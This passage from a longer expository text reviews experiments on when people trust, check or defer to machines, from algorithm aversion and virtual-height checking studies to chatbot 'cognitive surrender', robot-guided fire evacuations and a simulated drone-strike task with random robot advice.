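One proposed explanation is that people think their own case is unusual. Longoni and colleagues argue in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, that patients expect a machine to overlook what is special about them. They found that the resistance disappeared when the AI's care sounded personalised, or when it was for someone else. The explanation fits the meta-analysis well but the Filiz experiments badly. The students were choosing for customers or a company, so their own uniqueness was not at stake. The explanation also gives no reason to resist a machine more in driving than in dating, where knowing the customer matters at least as much.

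It is reasonable for some patients to worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about them. A system's average accuracy may not apply to someone who has a rare disease or whose body is unlike those in the data used to build it. But many people who feel unique have ordinary illnesses, and a hurried doctor can also miss what is unusual about a patient. It would help patients to know how well the machine and the doctor each perform on people of their age with the same condition.

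Bigman and Gray offer a different account in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). They found this aversion in driving, medicine, law and the military, and traced it to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. The grave situations in the first Filiz experiment came from three of these four fields, so moral discomfort could explain much of its result. It explains the follow-up less well, because there the same business decision became serious when the company might fail. Some students may have thought of the employees, but the instructions mentioned only profits and survival.

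The moral objection makes most sense when a success rate can't settle the question. Filiz and colleagues report that Utz, Wolfers and Göritz found a low preference for an algorithm when they asked about distributing ventilators among Covid-19 patients. However accurately an algorithm forecasts who will survive, someone still has to decide whether age or the chance of recovery should count. Whether an MRI scan contains a tumour, by contrast, is a factual question. A patient may still want a person to break the news, but that doesn't justify having a less accurate reader examine the scan.

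Betrayal aversion is a special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. In experiments with hypothetical airbags, Koehler and Gershoff (2003) found that many people accepted a higher overall risk of death to avoid an airbag that might itself kill them. Some passengers may feel the same about a car that drives itself into a wall, but a chauffeur who falls asleep also betrays the passenger, so betrayal aversion doesn't clearly favour the human driver. Neither Filiz experiment tests whether it does. Adults may reasonably accept a little extra danger to avoid a kind of death they find especially horrible, but a hospital manager has a much weaker case for accepting it on behalf of patients without asking them.

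The remaining explanation is doubt about the stated accuracy. A student may read that the algorithm succeeds 70% of the time and not quite believe it. Let w be the weight the student gives to the stated figures, and G the advantage in success rate that they would have expected the human to have before seeing any figures. The stated advantage of the algorithm is 0.10, so the student expects the human to do better when

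(1 − w) × G > w × 0.10.

Suppose a student thinks human drivers succeed 95% of the time and driverless cars 65%, so G is 0.30. If the student gives the stated figures a weight of 0.7, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.07, so the student picks the driver. For weather forecasts, G is probably close to zero, so the same student picks the algorithm. Different expectations about driving and weather could therefore produce the pattern in the first experiment without any effect of stakes. The visible cards removed doubt about the bonus, but not about what would happen to real passengers.

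This kind of doubt doesn't explain the follow-up, because the students considered the same program and consultant in both versions, and the inequality doesn't include the size of the loss. A student who guards against the worst case could still choose differently in the two versions. Such a student might think the program's real success rate is anywhere between 55% and 85%, and the consultant's between 58% and 62%. The program is better on average, but its worst case is slightly worse. A manager might accept that uncertainty for a small decision but refuse it when the company could fail. They might also be thinking about who would take the blame.

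People don't generally assume that algorithms are bad, though. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021), a representative survey of 3,086 Germans, most respondents underestimated how many errors algorithms make, and would have accepted even fewer than they estimated. Someone with such high expectations may consider an algorithm defective if it fails 30% of the time, yet see a 40% failure rate as normal for a human expert. Rejecting the algorithm for that reason would be a mistake, because the expert fails more often.

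Outside the laboratory, doubt about accuracy is the most reasonable of these explanations. The seller of a system may have tested it on easy cases, or chosen the most flattering result to report. A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. One participant in Freel and colleagues' study objected to an error that could have cost lives "in a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake".

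Even if the stated failure rates are correct, a machine that fails 30% of the time does more harm than a person who fails 40% of the time when its failures are on average more than a third worse. At those rates, a passenger should choose a chauffeur whose failures are mostly late arrivals over a driverless car whose failures are mostly crashes.

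## Whether danger or money makes people check a machine more carefully

Someone who has decided to use a machine still has to decide how closely to watch it. Under the checking rule, they should watch it more closely when an error would do them more harm. To find out whether people do this, researchers need participants who have something to lose, but no ethics committee would approve an experiment in which a careless volunteer could be seriously injured or killed.

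Experiments usually replace real stakes with small bonuses and cover stories, such as a simulated attack on a convoy. With so little to lose, even someone who distrusts the machine may follow it. Other researchers threaten poor performers with a longer session. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. Those participants felt more at risk, but overall they didn't differ from the others in trust, attention or performance. Virtual reality can go further and frighten people without hurting them.

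The international standard for machine safety defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An experimenter can therefore raise the risk by making errors more likely or by making their consequences worse. Both are reasons to check the machine more, but only a higher chance of error is a reason to trust it less. For example, raising a sound ramp from half a metre to 70 metres makes a fall more harmful but doesn't make the ramp more likely to fail.

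### A virtual ramp at 70 metres

For a dissertation on trust under risk, Hösterey developed a virtual reality test in which a mistake can end in a fall. Participants wear a headset and walk around the laboratory while they appear to be high above the ground. The validation study, *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, found that greater height had medium to large effects on how risky the task seemed, in both self-reports and objective measures.

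In a 2023 experiment with this test, 65 people played operators who repaired transmitters on another planet. A capsule carried them to each fault, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and they had to cross a ramp to reach it. Most of the planet's atmospheric conditions would damage the ramp unless the operators first coated it with the right alloy, which they could work out from four instrument readings. If they got it wrong, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't hurry back to the capsule fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

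An automatic aid helped with the diagnosis. For 31 participants, it only narrowed six harmful conditions to three, so they had to consult the readings themselves. The other 34 received a complete diagnosis and a recipe for the alloy, and could have crossed without looking at any readings. Both versions were always right, but participants knew only that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify it.

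Trust ratings did not differ with height, but behaviour did. At 70 metres, people given the finished diagnosis looked at more of the readings needed to confirm it and took about four seconds longer per repair, though some of that extra time may have been careful walking. The group given partial help checked equally at both heights but still took almost two seconds longer at 70 metres.

Even at 70 metres, people with the finished diagnosis checked less than those with partial help, though the gap was smaller than near the ground (0.69 standard deviations versus 0.94). Their checking also dropped clearly over the session near the ground, but much less at height.

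The checking rule predicts both the increased checking and the unchanged trust, because a higher ramp makes an error more serious but gives people no evidence about how often the aid errs. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that danger made no difference.

It is harder to say whether people checked enough. The aid never erred, so checking never prevented a fall, but participants couldn't know that. On a real ramp, every reading would be worth checking. Ten seconds of someone's time is worth about 5 cents at 18 euros an hour. If a fatal fall counts as a loss of 5 million euros, a ten-second check that caught every error would be worth making even if the aid erred only once in almost 100 million crossings. But the participants were standing safely on a laboratory floor, and some may have skipped readings for that reason.

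The researchers also excluded three people who had never checked the aid, despite the instructions, and one who had a severe fear of heights. Another person quit after first seeing the drop. Behaviour on a real ramp would probably vary more than it did among the remaining 65 participants.

### Rain, swerves and a threatened pay cut

Drivers also responded to risk in a simulator experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). The 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. Their simulated car had "Level 3" automation, one level above Tesla's system. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety.

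Each participant first drove 33 kilometres of motorway in sunshine, with a car that worked well. The second drive covered the same road in heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, but everyone received full pay.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
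| Average trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

These changes are large, and all are in line with the checking rule. But in the second drive the stakes were higher and the car also performed worse, and a driver who sees the car drift towards the next lane has good reason to watch it even with no money at stake. In some of the takeovers, drivers may only have been correcting the four swerves.

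The third drive supports this explanation. The car swerved strongly into the middle lane for about 20 seconds at a time, but there was no added risk from rain or threatened pay. Average trust still fell by roughly a third after the failure, and the group whose car failed early in the drive also watched the road more. Bad driving alone can therefore produce the kind of reaction seen in the second drive, although the swerves in the third drive were much stronger.

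The risky drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues reply that people usually trust automation more as they use it, so the order should have worked against their result. That is a fair reply about order, but the study still can't distinguish the effect of the car's swerves from the effect of the higher stakes. To do that, it would have needed some drivers to face the rain and the threat to their pay in a car that drove perfectly.

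Even in the risky drive, drivers spent 27% of the time, or about four minutes, watching video in a car that had repeatedly drifted towards the lane marking. That would be alarming on a real motorway, but drivers in the simulator could lose at most half of their payment.

### When trust predicts what people do

Trust and behaviour changed together in the driving experiment, but only behaviour changed in the virtual-height experiment. An earlier study, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), suggests that trust ratings are more informative when people have something to lose. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft with a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The high-risk group believed that poor performance would keep them in the laboratory longer without extra pay.

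More false alarms made people less likely to act on the system's warnings. Differences in trust ratings helped explain this in the high-risk group but not in the low-risk group. When ignoring an alarm has no consequences, people may do it out of boredom or convenience, regardless of how much they trust the system.

In a later study with the virtual ramp, Hösterey also found that a single question about trust helped to explain how the aid's reliability affected behaviour, but only under risk. None of the other trust measures helped to explain it at all. So even in dangerous settings, a questionnaire is a limited substitute for observing what people do. A 2026 review, *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, adds that when people report less trust in an AI system, they do not consistently rely on it less.

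Experiments using fictional scenarios have produced conflicting results on whether danger makes people rely on a machine more or less. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that participants relied less on an automated route planner when the scenario included more serious driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found the opposite in a military convoy scenario, where 40 participants could follow an automated tool or a human adviser. Participants relied more on the tool when an attack was more likely.

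Participants in the convoy study who chose the tool may just have been following the better evidence. The human adviser gave no reasons and, in the high-risk version, always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) repeated the convoy task with 126 students. A map showed past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity, while an intelligence officer on video recommended a different route. Students who felt the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but they trusted the map no more or less than other students did. However, the study measured how risky the task felt and did not vary the danger. Students who already trusted the officer may have taken the scenario more seriously, and so felt more at risk. The results also cover only trust, not which route the students chose.

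Together, the convoy and route-planning studies don't show that danger makes people rely on machines more or less. People's choices seem to depend on the alternative to the machine. Participants with a route planner could fall back on their own judgement, whereas those with a convoy had to weigh a tool against a person with a different opinion. Pearson and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in 2002 in which automatic systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The pilot told to climb instead obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so the two pilots trusted different sources even though both were in mortal danger.

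### Paying people to doubt a chatbot

Chatbot experiments usually put only money at stake, but they let researchers plant errors and count how many people catch them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

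In the first experiment, people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the machine's answer with little scrutiny. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would help. Of 450 participants, roughly half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

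| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They show better calibration, because people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Still, most people who saw a wrong answer followed it, even with money at stake.

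Even with the bonus and feedback, people's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and across all the puzzles where it was available, these people got 63.3% right, about the same as without it. However, the unaided figure rests on a single puzzle per person.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so the improvement may have little to do with stakes. Someone who follows the chatbot and immediately learns that its answer was wrong has reason to check the next one, even without a bonus. People often lack such feedback when the stakes are high. For example, a patient who follows bad advice about chest pain may not learn that it was wrong until it is too late.

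People may also lack time. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer about 20% of the time, but fewer than a third of those rejections led to a correct answer. With the bonus and feedback and no time limit, nearly nine in ten rejections did. In an emergency, people may suspect that the machine is wrong but still be unable to work out the right answer.

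### Money without feedback

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) better isolates the effect of money. Participants answered six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The study's AI model got almost all of them wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying they didn't know.

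In the third experiment, 843 people saw a reminder of these rules with every question. Money made those with access to the AI consult it less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They answered 16% of questions correctly, up from 11%, and admitted they didn't know on 8%, up from 2%. Without access to the AI, people with money at stake said they didn't know on 41% of questions.

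Under these payment rules, writing "I don't know" costs nothing, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. About 46% of the answers given by people without the AI were correct, just under the 50% needed to break even, compared with only about 17% for people with the AI. On average, people with the AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it would lose 3 cents.

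The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Money raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere. Some may have checked online and others may have trusted their own memory, so the results show that people relied on the AI less, but not how much more they checked.

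### Whether people check enough

Small payments may simply be too small to make checking worthwhile. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out a rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Accepting the AI's answer is the better choice when

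P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose the effort is worth 2 cents, and the reward and penalty are 10 cents each. The last term is then 0.10, so it makes sense to accept the AI's answer even if the AI is 10 percentage points less accurate. If the reward and penalty are 100 euros each, the same effort justifies a gap of only 0.01 percentage points. A sensible person could therefore make little effort in a laboratory experiment but check carefully at work, where the stakes are higher.

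In the puzzle experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and motivated people solved 64% of the puzzles alone. If solving the puzzles themselves would have corrected 64% of the chatbot's errors, it was worth about 6 cents per puzzle, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. At a minute per puzzle, that is less than $4 an hour. Some of the people who accepted wrong answers may have reasonably decided that 6 cents wasn't worth the effort.

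The effect of payment also depends on which answers earn it. Holstein and colleagues ran an experiment in which 180 people classified distorted photographs, and some earned a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves. When the bonus applied only to photographs on which the AI was unsure, people over-relied on the AI less and performed better. When the bonus applied to every photograph, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. A reward for checking works best where the machine is weak, because checking everything wastes effort if the machine is usually better than the person.

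The virtual ramp experiment is the best evidence that danger itself makes people check more, because only the height changed. Checking did increase, but it remained incomplete and would be far too little if people could really fall. None of these experiments shows what people do when a mistake could kill them or end their career. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that medical, legal and educational settings are the next step.

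Higher stakes will also do little to make people check if they badly underestimate how often the machine is wrong. In the second film experiment, people with access to the AI and money at stake were on average 73.5% confident in their answers, but got only 17% right. If their confidence had been justified, answering would have earned them almost 5 cents per question, so they had no reason to say "I don't know". With 10,000 euros at risk, someone who is 73.5% sure has an expected loss of 2,650 euros and should certainly check, but someone who is 99.99% sure has an expected loss of one euro and may not bother.

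## Why people defer to machines as they defer to people

Most people don't know how often a machine makes mistakes, so they may judge it as they would a stranger. A stranger who gives directions promptly and in a steady voice usually knows the way. A navigation system sounds just as steady when its map is wrong, so the habit of judging by voice makes sense only with people.

Extending habits learned with people to machines is a kind of social conditioning. No experiment could disprove this explanation if it counts following a machine as deference learned from people and refusing to follow one as suspicion learned from people.

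### A definition that an experiment could refute

A testable version needs a habit that people already have with one another, a feature of the machine that triggers it, and a change in reliance that occurs whatever the machine's accuracy. Let R(a, s) be the share of people who follow a machine that is right with probability a. Set s to 1 if the machine has the triggering feature, such as a human voice, and to 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the habit is then

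R(a, 1) − R(a, 0).

Suppose 60% of drivers follow a navigation system that shows its route as text, and 70% follow the same system when it speaks. The voice has then increased the share who follow it by 10 percentage points. The increase should be similar whether the system is usually right or often wrong, because the voice is not evidence that the route is right.

Drivers' willingness to follow a system with a voice is evidence of a habit learned from people only if the voice is unrelated to the system's quality. If manufacturers gave voices only to their best systems, drivers who followed the voice would have learned something true about machines. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding the voice at random. They should also check that the same feature sways people when the adviser is human, since otherwise the effect isn't a habit learned from people.

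A voice could change drivers' behaviour by making them think the system is more accurate, or by making them feel rude for ignoring it. Publishing the system's error rate should correct a mistaken belief about its accuracy but would do little to stop drivers deferring to it out of politeness.

### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people are polite to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their best-known experiment, published in 1994. Students learned facts about American culture from a desktop computer, took a test, and then read the computer's praise for its own teaching. Some rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in the next room.

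Students rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, just as people tend to be kinder about someone who asks them directly. The average rating was 5.6 on the original computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. The computer had no face or voice and referred to itself only as "this computer".

This idea became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. According to the theory, people know that a computer isn't a person but apply social rules to it anyway, without thinking. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that our brains evolved to react automatically to anything that behaves socially, because for almost all of human history only living creatures did. Other experiments were consistent with this. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists findings that people prefer computers that flatter them, and cooperate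 more with a computer on their own colour-coded team. People also applied gender stereotypes to computers, according to *Talking body*.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. The original difference was more than one and a half standard deviations, but the new data suggest that any difference is smaller than half of one.

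Heyselaar concludes that CASA may apply only to new technology, and that the effect has worn off for desktop computers. But a failed replication can't show that an effect has worn off, because the effect may never have been as large as the original study suggested. That study had only twenty students, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Other studies don't settle the matter either. Heyselaar cites social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003, when chatbots were surely new to most people. Today's participants may also assume that all computers share data, as Heyselaar acknowledges, and so may have been polite on both machines.

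Chatbots may be different, since they converse far more like people than a 1990s desktop did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still apply to them for this reason, and because they are still new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another possibility, that frequent users gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may still say "please" to it but stop treating its fluency as a sign of knowledge.

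Being polite to a computer costs nothing, so none of this shows that people would follow one into danger.

### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and other researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire to test whether people would defer to a robot. Their paper, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes how volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it navigate badly on the way.

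While the volunteers were behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They had entered through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly. With only 13 people, though, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as one in five. The researchers then tried other failures on 16 more volunteers. They told some that the robot had broken down, and for others they had it point during the fire to a dark room blocked by furniture. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through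 the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 volunteers in the follow-up tests did as the robot indicated.

A later study had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting participants. About 95% followed a robot's guidance towards a distant, less familiar exit.

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". People do defer to authority in emergencies, sometimes disastrously, which is why airlines train crews to challenge a captain. But to show that the robot's authority mattered, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as a lit arrow pointing to the same exit. If all 26 people had followed the arrow too, the robot's authority would not explain the result.

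The volunteers also had sensible reasons to follow the robot. The hallway they had come through was full of smoke, and they probably didn't know the building well. The robot's label suggested it was designed for fires, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might still have an accurate map of the emergency exits. Following it towards a dark room full of furniture is much harder to defend.

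The volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was fake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered this, as well as whether volunteers were being polite to the robot or believed the experiment required them to follow it. Politeness to a robot would be social conditioning, but a volunteer who follows the robot to complete the experiment is deferring to the human researchers.

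### When people stop following

People are less forgiving in some simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 235 people online to find their way out of virtual mazes. Participants chose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. They were either offered a bonus for getting out quickly or given a time limit to survive. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and was closely linked to whether people chose to use it.

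People abandoned a bad robot guide in a maze but followed one through smoke. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling real danger may itself make people trust a robot too much. It adds that people may want to shift responsibility onto the robot, though doing so would not protect them in a fire. The difference may also have more ordinary causes, since the maze participants could think before choosing and had already seen the robot fail at the same task.

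Virtual reality provides some evidence against the danger explanation. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that reproduced a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality. People's choice of exit and their trust in the robot closely matched the physical version, although the virtual fire posed no physical danger. Still, virtual reality can frighten people, as it did on the 70-metre ramp, so the match doesn't rule out an effect of fear.

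In another virtual evacuation, a crowd running the other way discouraged people from following the robot more than the robot's mistakes did. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports the results for robots that led people all the way to an exit and for robots that only pointed them towards the next robot.

| Share who followed | No crowd, no earlier mistake | No crowd, earlier mistake | Crowd, no earlier mistake | Crowd, earlier mistake |
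|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot led the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robot pointed to the next robot | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. Copying a crowd is a social habit too, but in this study it drew people away from the robot. It can also be sensible, because a crowd may know where the fire is.

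*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual shooting on a university campus, designed to test whether people follow robots only because they think the experiment requires it. Before the attack, the robot encourages participants to explore on their own and tells them they can use any exit. In one version, it switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The paper doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

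Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and sound authoritative, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, because many people ignore alarms. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. The habit of obeying flashing lights would have helped them if such a robot had led them to an exit.

### Random advice about whom to kill

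An experiment with a simulated armed drone comes closer to the test the definition requires. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Half were marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, participants answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

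The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with participants on half of the 12 trials. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

In the first experiment, with 135 students, people reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy on those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, people reversed 67.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

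UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's own account, says that final choices fell to about 50% correct, but that figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy across all trials in the first experiment was probably around 63%.

Uncertainty explains part of the deference. Students who reversed an answer had started out 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who stood firm. Let p be the chance that the participant is right and r the chance that the robot is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the robot is the one that is right with probability

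r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)].

This is more than half whenever r is larger than p, so participants should switch if they think the robot is more accurate than they are. In the second experiment they did think so, rating the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Switching was therefore reasonable, but their belief that the robot was more accurate was mistaken.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers. If we read that figure as a probability, they should have expected even a perfect robot to disagree on 5.4 of the 12 trials. The random robot disagreed on six, so its disagreements would hardly have seemed suspicious.

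People who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that they trusted its competence and weren't merely conforming. That is probably right, but participants rated the robot after the task, so those who had just given in to it four times had a motive to rate it as intelligent.

Simple obedience is a weaker explanation for the results. The robot's introduction left the final decision to participants, and they resisted the robot's advice more when they had first identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. The second experiment also varied how human the machine seemed.

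| Machine | Reversals when it disagreed | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | Rated human likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked about each choice | 67.9% | 4.00 | 2.61 |
| Box-like machine with the same speech | 68.9% | 4.17 | 2.54 |
| Box-like machine that gave its verdicts as text | 65.1% | 3.97 | 2.30 |

All three machines were equally accurate, so the differences in the reversal column measure R(a, 1) − R(a, 0). Talking about each choice raised the reversal rate by three or four percentage points, and a humanlike body added nothing further. This effect is small compared with the 65.1% of answers that people reversed for a machine that only displayed text.

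However, even that machine had a voice when it explained the task, and people rated it as somewhat human, so its results don't show how people would respond to a bare instrument reading. No one received the same random advice from a human partner, either. If people had also reversed two-thirds of their answers for a human, they might be applying one general rule to any adviser who seems competent.

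### Names, voices and confident answers

Human features had a clearer effect on trust in an earlier driving study. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People who rode with Iris reported more trust than those in the nameless self-driving car and stayed calmer in a simulated crash that another driver caused. The experiment didn't measure reliance, meaning whether people would have let Iris drive when they could take over.

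A chatbot's wording can have similar effects. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. A long, fluent explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, since most of us run out of things to say about subjects we don't understand, but a language model can write fluently and at length about anything.

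In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This might mean that people listen for a speaker's doubt, as they would with a friend, but the effects of the two kinds of phrase may not differ. Relying less on doubtful answers is also useful if the system expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

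*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that telling users an adviser is an AI doesn't remove its human features, though it may change how people interpret them. The label can even increase reliance. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in an experiment with real payments that merely knowing advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it conflicted with the available evidence and their own assessment, which often harmed them and sometimes harmed others.

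People defer to advice labelled as AI even though they know from the label that the adviser isn't human, which casts some doubt on the idea that people defer to machines because machines seem human. They may believe that computers are generally good at such tasks, perhaps from years of using calculators and route planners. Or they may treat "AI" as a credential, like "doctor", which would be a habit learned from dealing with people. Testing the same advice with a human expert's label and the same stated accuracy would help to distinguish these explanations.

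### Refusing an adviser that can't feel guilt

Dealing with people also teaches us to ask what an adviser has to lose. Patients let a surgeon they barely know operate on them partly because a careless surgeon would feel guilty and could lose their licence. A machine has no conscience or licence, so someone with this habit may refuse to rely on it however confident it sounds. Bigman and Gray found that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines can't fully think or feel, which fits this account. Betrayal aversion may add to the reluctance.

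It makes sense to trust people more when they have something to lose. Suppose a surgeon makes a serious error in 4% of operations when they have nothing to lose, but in only 2% when a mistake could end their career. A patient who can't look up error rates should prefer the surgeon who has something to lose. Suppose also that a surgical robot makes a serious error in 1% of operations. The threat of punishment won't make it more careful, but its error rate already reflects the care that went into building and testing it. A patient who refuses the robot because nobody can punish it, and chooses the surgeon with something to lose, doubles their risk. They might still want someone to answer for an error, for the sake of justice or compensation, but wanting that won't make the operation safer.

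Social habits could therefore lead people either to defer to machines or to refuse them, and the idea is useful only if it predicts which. One plausible prediction is that people defer when a machine is already giving confident instructions, and refuse when they have time to choose between a machine and a person. The evacuees had a robot in front of them and no human guide. The students in the Filiz experiments chose in advance between an algorithm and a human expert, and were more reluctant to pick the algorithm when the situation was serious.

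The two groups differed in many other ways, so this comparison proves little, but the prediction is easy to test. Researchers could add a human guide to the staged fire who points to a different exit than the robot does, and tell participants that the robot has the better record. If people want an adviser with a conscience and something to lose, most should still follow the human. If they simply follow whichever adviser they think is more accurate, most should follow the robot.

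## How familiarity reduces fear and attention

Most participants in these experiments encountered the machine only once, for an hour or less. People who use a machine every day usually become less afraid of it and often watch it less closely. Paying less attention is dangerous only if the machine needs someone to watch it.

### Lifts without operators

Early lifts needed an operator to bring the car level with the floor and open the doors. By about 1900, passengers could run some lifts by pressing a button, but many didn't want to. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), Lee Gray, a historian of lifts, says that people walked in, looked around and walked straight out to find the operator. According to Henn, it took more than 50 years for the public to become comfortable with automatic lifts.

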